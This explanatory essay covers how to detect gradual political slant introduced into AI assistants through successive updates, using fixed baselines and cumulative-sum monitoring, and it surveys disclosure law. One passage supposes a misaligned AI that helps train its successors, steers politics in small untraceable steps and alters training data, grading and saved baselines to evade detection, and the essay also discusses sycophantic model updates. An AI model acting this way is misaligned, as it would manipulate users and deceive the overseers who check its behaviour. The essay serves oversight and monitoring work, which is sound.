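If a provider shifted its assistant's political answers overnight, the new answers would reach users before anyone could reverse the change. In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling back an update that made its assistant flatter users five days after the rollout began, even though the fault was obvious and the company wanted to fix it. A political slant introduced in the last five days of a campaign could therefore last until the polls closed, even if people noticed it just as quickly.

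More people also ask about politics just before an election. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 UK general election. It is therefore plausible to guess that 3% of an assistant's users would ask about a vote in its last three days.

A sudden slant is harder to keep secret because testers can compare the assistant's answers with those from the week before. By the usual sample-size formula, a tester needs about 390 answers from each version to detect a shift of 10 percentage points, and software can collect that many in a day. Ordinary users would probably still miss the change.

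The tester also has to check at the right time. A weekly check has only about a 43% chance of falling during a slant that lasts three days. Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, AI Watchman, recorded what may have been a similarly brief change. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT‑5 refused more prompts about abortion than usual. A week later, its refusals were back to their earlier level. These results are preliminary and do not establish why the refusals rose.

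### The same slant in ten steps

If the provider introduces the same 10-point shift over ten updates, one point at a time, detecting the difference between neighbouring versions takes about 39,200 answers from each. Testing all eleven versions against their neighbours would therefore take about 431,000 answers. Detecting the difference between the first and last versions takes only about 390 answers from each, or fewer than 800 in total.

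A gradual slant has less effect than a sudden one while it is building up. If the ten steps are evenly spaced over a year, the slant averages 5.5 points, so users get just over half the exposure that a full slant from the first day would have given them. The difference matters less if the aim is to influence a vote at the end of the year, because the full slant is in place by then.

A company can also let its assistant drift unintentionally if it compares each version only with the previous one. The two small falls in the health scores of ChatGPT's free model in 2026 suggest how this can happen.

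There is some evidence of gradual political drift. *Changing Tunes* tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly and increasingly to the right, often when a company released a new version. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly in response to shifting politics in Washington. Both findings can be right if the drift was too small for a quiz to detect, and neither shows that anyone intended it.

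### Keeping a fixed baseline

To guard against slant that builds up in small steps, researchers can save an assistant's current answers to a set of questions and compare every later version with that same set. They have to save the answers in advance because, as Metaxa and Engler point out, nobody can find out later how an assistant would have answered a question that it wasn't asked at the time.

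A lost baseline is hard to rebuild once the model has been retired. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) gives a median lifespan of about 16.4 months for 22 retired models from three providers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in a year. At that pace, ten updates would take two years, and the first version would probably be gone before the last arrived. Some models disappear much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it named were gone about ten weeks after its tests, and recommends treating the saved answers as the main record. According to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), the base version of GPT‑5 was due to retire in December 2026, after which nobody could add to a baseline taken from it.

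Some users had a similar idea. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who, when Claude Opus 4.1 came out, urged others to "screenshot and save everything you can so you have proof".

A few screenshots would not be enough to measure a slant. If $n$ is the number of saved answers and about half of them lean right, the smallest shift a researcher can reliably detect, even with unlimited answers from the new version, is

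$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

The smallest detectable shift is 14 percentage points with 100 saved answers from the old model, about 4.4 with 1,000, and about 1.4 with 10,000. Once the old model is gone, later testing cannot make up for having saved too few answers.

The test conditions also have to stay the same. Vasilyev shuffled his list of presidential actions each day, and every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, most likely because of the new order. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results could differ by up to about three points between server instances. Researchers should therefore take several baseline measurements on different days to learn how much an unchanged assistant's answers vary.

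### Adding up small differences

A baseline is more useful if researchers compare new answers with it regularly, but regular checks produce false alarms. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calculates that if each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes each check more likely to miss a small shift.

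A method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from all the checks instead. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect when medical AI systems get worse, describes it as effective for subtle, gradual changes. Each week the researchers take the share of answers that lean right and subtract the baseline share. They subtract a small allowance for chance and add what remains to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. Chance pushes the total up one week and down another, while a lasting shift keeps adding to it. If $x_t$ is this week's share, $b$ the baseline and $k$ the allowance, the running total is

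$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-b-k)$$

The researchers investigate when $C_t$ passes a limit they chose in advance. They keep a second total for shifts to the left.

Suppose they collect 400 independent answers a week, so each week's share is typically off by about 2.5 points, and the slant grows by one point every four weeks. A common choice is to set the allowance at half the typical error, or 1.25 points, and the limit at five times the error, or 12.5 points.

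| Weeks | Slant, in points | Added to the total each week | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 9–12 | 3 | 1.75 | 10.0 |
| 13 | 4 | 2.75 | 12.75 |

In this example the total passes the limit in week 13, just after the fourth step. Real results would fluctuate, so the alarm could come some weeks earlier or later. According to the standard tables for this method, an unchanged assistant with a well-measured baseline would cause a false alarm about once in 465 weeks, or nine years. A lower limit would catch a slant sooner but raise more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off. At OpenAI's prices for GPT‑4.1, a year of weekly checks with 300-token answers would cost well under $100.

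The running total shows that answers have moved, but investigators also need to know whether they moved gradually or all at once. In Vasilyev's results for Mistral, a single change on 27 September looked like steady drift when scores were grouped by the number of days between them. Scores on the same action differed by an average of 0.67 points when they were a day apart and about 1.0 when they were 25 days apart. Most of that increase came from the September change, which fell between only 3% of the pairs of days that were one day apart, half of those ten days apart and all of those at least 16 days apart. The daily scores showed the sudden drop clearly. Investigators can also compare the date of a sudden change with release notes or a company's internal logs.

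### Innocent reasons for a shift

Ordinary updates also change political answers, sometimes by a lot. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how consistently helpful models were across politically contrasting pairs of requests. GPT‑5 scored 86.8%, GPT‑5.1 72.3%, GPT‑5.2 50.8% and GPT‑5.5 76.3%. The higher score for GPT‑5.5 makes it less likely that the two earlier falls were part of a plan.

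If ten updates each move an assistant's answers by one point in a random direction, the total shift will typically be about three points. The chance that all ten go the same way is one in 512. A long run in one direction is therefore worth investigating, though the cause may be innocent, such as a training method the company used every time.

Refusals can make versions hard to compare. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT‑4 answered 97.6% of opinion questions in March 2023 but only 22.1% in June. Researchers who discarded the refusals would have compared answers to nearly all the questions in March with answers to fewer than a quarter of them in June. Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda found that Claude took a position on abortion 35% of the time with strongly conservative users but almost never with other users.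 A baseline should therefore count refusals as results.

An assistant's answers may also change because the facts have changed. For example, it should answer a question about a tariff differently once economists have measured the tariff's effects. To account for this, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, separated questions that election news should affect from questions it should not. They put more than 12,000 versions of their questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. A lasting shift in answers to the second kind of question suggests that the model has changed.

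The researchers found several sudden shifts. One, on 2 October, coincided with a switch to a newer snapshot of GPT‑4o. Another, on 3 September, appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the researchers could not explain it. The cause may be something the tests had in common, such as the software that sent the questions. Separating questions about current events from the others also did not always work as intended. In late September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted only on the questions about current events, even though the model had no internet access.

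The hardest objection is that there is no agreed neutral point. Metaxa and Engler argue that the trade-off between political neutrality and accuracy has no "objective" answer. The first version, which serves as the fixed baseline, may already have been slanted. If it leaned 10 points to the left, an update that corrected this would trigger the same alert as one that made a neutral assistant lean 10 points to the right. The saved answers can show how far and in which direction an assistant has moved, but people would still disagree about whether the move was an improvement.

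### Who could keep it up

Gradual steering also requires control over many releases. If each release carries a 10% chance that somebody will discover the slant or accidentally undo it, the chance of completing ten steps is only about 35%. Retraining may also weaken earlier steps, so a gradual slant needs maintenance. If someone adds one point of slant at each release but only 80% of the existing slant survives each retraining, the slant will be about 4.5 points after ten releases instead of 10, and it can never exceed five. These percentages are made up for illustration.

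No public evidence shows that anyone has secretly shifted an assistant's politics step by step, so any view of who could do it rests on argument. A lone employee seems better suited to a sudden change. The unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt lasted from hours to a week, and someone who had to make ten such edits would risk being caught each time. An employee could avoid repeated edits by altering something the company reuses, such as its instructions for grading political answers, but this would probably produce a constant slant unless the employee kept changing the instructions. Repeated changes would be even harder for an outside intruder, since the company might block the intruder's access between releases.

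A company's leaders are in the best position to sustain a gradual slant. They approve every release and can describe each step as an improvement. Facebook kept its 2018 News Feed formula for years despite its researchers' warnings. But every release also involves staff who might object or talk to a reporter.

A company could also gradually give its assistant a political slant without planning to, which seems more likely than a conspiracy. If most of its users lean one way and it always releases the version they rate highest, small steps in that direction could add up. GPT‑4o became more flattering over at least two updates, partly because OpenAI gave so much weight to what users liked. Nobody has shown that the same process has produced a political slant.

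A misaligned AI system that helps to build its successors might get the repeated access that an employee lacks. It would also have a reason to prefer small steps, since a sudden shift would be easier to date and trace. But each new model would have to share the aim or carry out its part unknowingly. Experiments have shown that a model can pass a preference to another model through seemingly unrelated data, but not that a political slant can grow this way over ten generations. Anthropic's assessments also suggest that current models are bad at hiding what they do. The risk would increase if a company let the same family of models write the training data, grade the answers and maintain the saved baseline answers, because a model could then alter all the evidence except copies kept outside the company.

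## Rules on testing and disclosing updates

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires an AI company to check whether an update has changed its assistant's political slant, or to tell the public if it has. Some laws cover updates and others cover political content, but most let the company decide whether a change is big enough for the law to apply.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Does it cover a change in behaviour? | Who the company must tell, and when | Does it mention slant? |
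|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, if the change materially affects a serious risk | The EU's AI Office, before a planned change | No, but the Code covers large-scale manipulation |
| EU Digital Services Act | For ChatGPT, from January 2027 | Perhaps, if a critical impact is likely | The European Commission, once the company has assessed the risk; the public much later | No, but it covers elections and media pluralism |
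| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only for a "substantially modified" model | The public, by the day of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| US federal procurement rules | Yes, for federal purchases | Depends on the contract | The agency buying the system | Yes |
| China's rules on algorithms and generative AI | Yes | Yes, for important updates | The regulator, before launch and after changes to the filing | Yes, answers must follow official values |
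| US state consumer protection laws | Yes | Yes, if the company misled people | Nobody in advance | No |

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. A provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give some information to businesses that build products on the model, but it doesn't have to give this information to people who use a chat app.

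Companies that provide the most capable models have further duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety report before they release such a model. They must update the report if a change materially undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and further post-training can be such a change. They must finish the updated report before releasing a planned change of this kind to users.

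This is the closest European law comes to requiring a test before an update, but the company first decides which changes are material. OpenAI expected the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have decided that it didn't need a new report.

The Code's list of serious risks includes harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. A company's secret plan to slant its assistant's answers before an election could fit that description, but an accidental slant probably would not, because it would not be strategic.

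The Commission's guidelines give one numerical threshold for a large modification, based on computing power. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that it applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many other changes to a deployed assistant. These include edits to the system prompt, like those that shifted Grok's political answers in 2025.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

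The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status, which brings stricter duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, against a threshold of 45 million, and fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

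The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess the risks of their services every year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to elections and media pluralism, so a slanted assistant is well within the law's subject matter.

It is less clear that an ordinary update would trigger an assessment. "Functionalities" most naturally means features, such as the charts and forms that ChatGPT gained in October 2026. A retrained model can change every answer without adding a feature. The Commission has applied this duty to an assistant, but that case also concerned features. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them.

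OpenAI might also argue that the duties cover only answers for which ChatGPT searches the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that most people don't experience ChatGPT this way. They think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI must also assess. The Commission seems to favour that reading, since it says it can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and its related systems, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

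The public will wait much longer for the results than the five days the GPT‑4o update lasted. Companies send their reports to regulators at once but publish them only after an outside audit, and can take up to three months to do so, as the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* describes. The first companies, designated in April 2023, had until late November 2024 to publish. If OpenAI follows the same 19-month schedule, its first public report will be due around the end of March 2028.

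Earlier reports by other companies have also disappointed outside readers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* concluded that the first round of reports fell far short of its potential. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found that the second round, in November 2025, made little substantive progress on elections and civic debate.

Access to data may be more useful than the reports. Researchers vetted by regulators can request a company's data to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can collect only publicly accessible data, which is less useful for studying an assistant than a social network because conversations with an assistant are private.

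### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. By the time they release a new model of this kind, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must publish a report on their website with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

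The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Outsiders can then hold a developer to its written standard, but the developer can set a high threshold for what counts as substantial.

SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An update that moved everyone's answers on immigration by ten points would pose no such risk. Even if OpenAI published a report on that update, the report could be complete and accurate without mentioning politics.

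New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law would count a slant in an assistant's answers as such an incident.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump was planning an executive order to bar states from regulating AI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Congress or the courts would have to override them.

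### Rules on political content

The US government has a rule on slant, but only for the AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Guidance in December 2025 directed agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

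The word "intentionally" excludes a slant that arises by accident in training. The order also lets a company comply by disclosing material such as its system prompt or test results, so an agency may learn about a slant that ChatGPT's ordinary users don't know about. If the agency and the public use the same model, the agency's contract could still protect the public indirectly, but the company could give the government a different system prompt.

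China has the most demanding rules. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator before offering the service to the public. If the registered details change, the company has ten working days to update the filing. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests behind the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers who check 1,000 of the model's answers must find at least 90% acceptable. The company must assess the model again after an important update.

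China's rules include much that Western law lacks, such as a fixed set of questions, a pass mark and a repeat test after updates. But their purpose is very different. They require answers to uphold "core socialist values", so an assistant passes if it leans towards the government's position and may fail if it gives the government's critics equal space. The tests are good evidence that a state can make companies check political content regularly, but they also show how a state might use that power to favour its own position.

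### Arizona's lawsuit

Even if no rule applies before an update, a government can sue afterwards. Arizona was one of eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, filed the complaint in Maricopa County under the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act. The complaint alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

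The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, especially in how it treats young people. They also seek penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. In Florida's earlier case, penalties could reach $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. If a court counted violations per user, a widely used update could become very expensive.

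The prospect of such a bill may encourage companies to test more carefully. Fifteen days after Arizona sued, OpenAI made ChatGPT's free model less flattering. Tom's Guide mentions both events in one article, but there is no evidence that the lawsuit caused the change, and OpenAI had been trying to reduce flattery since 2025.

Consumer law is poorly suited to dealing with political slant. A state has to show that the company misled people, for example by promising neutrality while knowing that its assistant leaned one way, so a company that promised nothing would be safer. The states' complaints about flattery also involve deaths and mental health crises, but a court would not recognise a one-point shift in a user's view on rent control as an injury. Lawsuits are also slow. Arizona sued nearly 18 months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, and a judgment against a company that had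 slanted its assistant before an election would come long after the vote.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Few laws require disclosure, so the public mostly depends on what companies choose to publish. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall released a scorecard of disclosure practices at nine companies that sell access to their own models. It has up to 29 questions on subjects such as version names, change logs and safety tests.

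The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8, though limited access to Meta's API made some of its practices hard to check. The business-focused company Cohere scored slightly higher than OpenAI as a percentage, because two questions did not apply to it, as it has no comparable chatbot.

The nine companies were good at announcing new models, and eight keep a public change log. But fewer than half describe changes in how an existing version behaves, and only two point out changes that affect safety. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to one model after another through ten documented releases in 19 months.

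Seven of the companies publish numerical safety results, but none lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one it tested. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT‑5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers use snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic was the only company to name a fixed version that developers can also use. But some of its figures were the highest results from several internal versions, and users cannot confirm that the prompt and safety filters match those in the tests.

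Disclosure is weaker for chat apps. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot says which model snapshot the chatbot uses. A researcher who finds a slant in the app therefore can't be sure which API model to test.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that this is a choice rather than a technical limit. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies every deployment by a fingerprint of its contents. OpenAI could publish such a fingerprint without revealing GPT‑6's weights, but outsiders could not recalculate it, so they would need an auditor with access to confirm that it was genuine.

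The scorecard also shows that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, the systematic testing and comparison of models, in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict using their services to build or support competing products, which a company could interpret broadly to cover tests it disliked. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in 2025, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

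That was a dispute between direct competitors. Academics have tested the same companies' models for political slant and published unflattering results, so the clauses don't prevent all independent research. They may still discourage researchers who can't risk a legal fight or the loss of an account. Abraham and Bucknall propose a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. Researchers would have to explain their methods and notify the company within a set period. It would be better to notify the company after the test, since a company warned in advance could treat the tester's account differently.

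A single rater did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree. The average also depends on how many points each question carries. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting a zero. Much of the evidence dates from about May 2026, before OpenAI's dated safety addendum that October. A low score shows only that outsiders could not find the information, not that the company hid a change.

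### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws that refer to a "material" or "substantial" change leave companies to interpret those words. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing them with three measurable triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the whole model again |
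| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety filters, search, router, tools or similar parts | Record and disclose it within a fixed time |

The component trigger, which requires disclosure whenever a company changes part of an assistant, would fill the largest gap in current law because it does not depend on anyone predicting the change's effect. In the summer of 2025, it would have required xAI to disclose every edit to Grok's prompt, and OpenAI to report, before users found out, that it was testing a router for sensitive conversations. Its weakness is that a company cannot disclose an edit that a lone employee makes without its knowledge, so the trigger needs software that records each change automatically.

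Only the drift trigger could catch a slant introduced through training, but an average over thousands of mostly non-political prompts could hide it. Chishti and colleagues avoid a similar problem in software by dividing their tests into categories, each with its own pass mark. A regulator could do the same with political topics. It would also have to measure drift from a fixed starting point, because otherwise a company could stay just below the threshold with every update.

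Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter. That is reasonable for a general safety proposal, but for political slant it leaves the most disputed decision to whoever writes the prompts.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future updates to some AI products. The FDA normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before it reaches patients, which would be impractical for software that its maker retrains often. Since late 2022, the law has therefore let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its product.

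The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. A company that sells software for finding tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. It would commit to releasing a new version only if that version still found, say, 95% of tumours in a separate set of images. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release every update that meets these conditions without applying again. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to find fractures, needs a new review.

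An AI company could draw up a similar plan for its assistant. It might commit to testing each update on 20 political topics, releasing it if the assistant's answers shift by no more than ten points on any topic, and calling in outside reviewers otherwise. Small changes would go ahead without delay, and the company would set its limits before it knew the results. OpenAI had no such limit for flattery in April 2025, so it could decide that good ratings outweighed its testers' unease.

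The comparison fails in other respects. A biopsy can show whether the X-ray software was right about a tumour, but no test can establish how sympathetic an assistant should be to a tax cut. The software also performs one task, while people use ChatGPT for almost everything, so no plan could list all the ways its behaviour might change. Few people object when the FDA decides how accurate a cancer test must be, but if a government agency had to approve an assistant's political answers before release, the party in power would control whether those answers could reach hundreds of millions of people.

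A workable version would borrow the advance commitments but leave out government approval. The company would publish its plan, and independent auditors would check whether it had followed the plan.

### Notice, staged release and outside testing

Public notice of updates would cost companies the least of the possible new duties, because they already know when they change a prompt or a model and would only have to publish a dated entry. Researchers would then know when to compare answers. But notice on the day of release comes too late for anyone who has not saved the old version's answers. Companies could solve this by giving notice in advance or by keeping the old version available to researchers for a few months. Keeping the old version available is better where speed matters, because it does not delay the update.

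A compulsory waiting period could do harm by delaying fixes. If the law had required 14 days' notice of every change in April 2025, users would have had the flattering version of GPT‑4o for another two weeks. Any waiting period therefore needs an exception for rollbacks and urgent safety fixes, with the company explaining the change soon afterwards. A company could abuse the exception by calling an ordinary update urgent, but it would have to make that claim in writing, and regulators could check it.

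Staged release limits the number of people exposed to a fault. If a company with 1.2 billion users gives an update to 1% of them for a week, only 12 million people get it during that time. The other users have to wait for any improvement. This delay was a considerable drawback for GPT‑6.2, which handled difficult conversations with teenagers much better than the model it replaced. Staged release also doesn't protect against slant unless somebody tests for it during that week. OpenAI first tried the April 2025 update on a small group of users, who responded favourably.

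The computing needed for outside testing is cheap. Collecting enough answers to detect a ten-point shift in any of 20 topics would cost about $54 per version at the API prices OpenAI charged for GPT‑4.1. Most of the expense would be in staff, legal review and disputes over the results. These expenses would burden a small company more than OpenAI, which is a reason to apply the duty only above a certain number of users, as the DSA does.

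If the test questions never change, companies will learn to pass them by training their models on them, deliberately or not, while the models' other answers can still drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, though they acknowledge that this would reduce the problem without removing it. Secret questions also create a new problem when they test political neutrality, because a company that fails has good reason to ask who wrote them.

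Governments have already shown how they might use such a test. The US order on neutral AI gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and gives no example from the right. China's standard protects the government from criticism. The DSA has broader aims and more safeguards, but *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that the law's list of risks is long and ambiguous enough to cover a huge range of policy. A regulator under political pressure could treat one side's arguments as a risk to "civic discourse".

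Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring companies to disclose how far their assistants' answers have shifted, without requiring them to hold any particular position. Even a disclosure rule may be difficult in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they handled content such as extremism and misinformation, finding that it probably violated their freedom of speech. A duty to publish the date and type of each change would be easier to defend because it requires no opinion about politics. Researchers from different political camps could then test the assistants with their own questions and publish competing results, provided the law guaranteed them access to the version the public uses.
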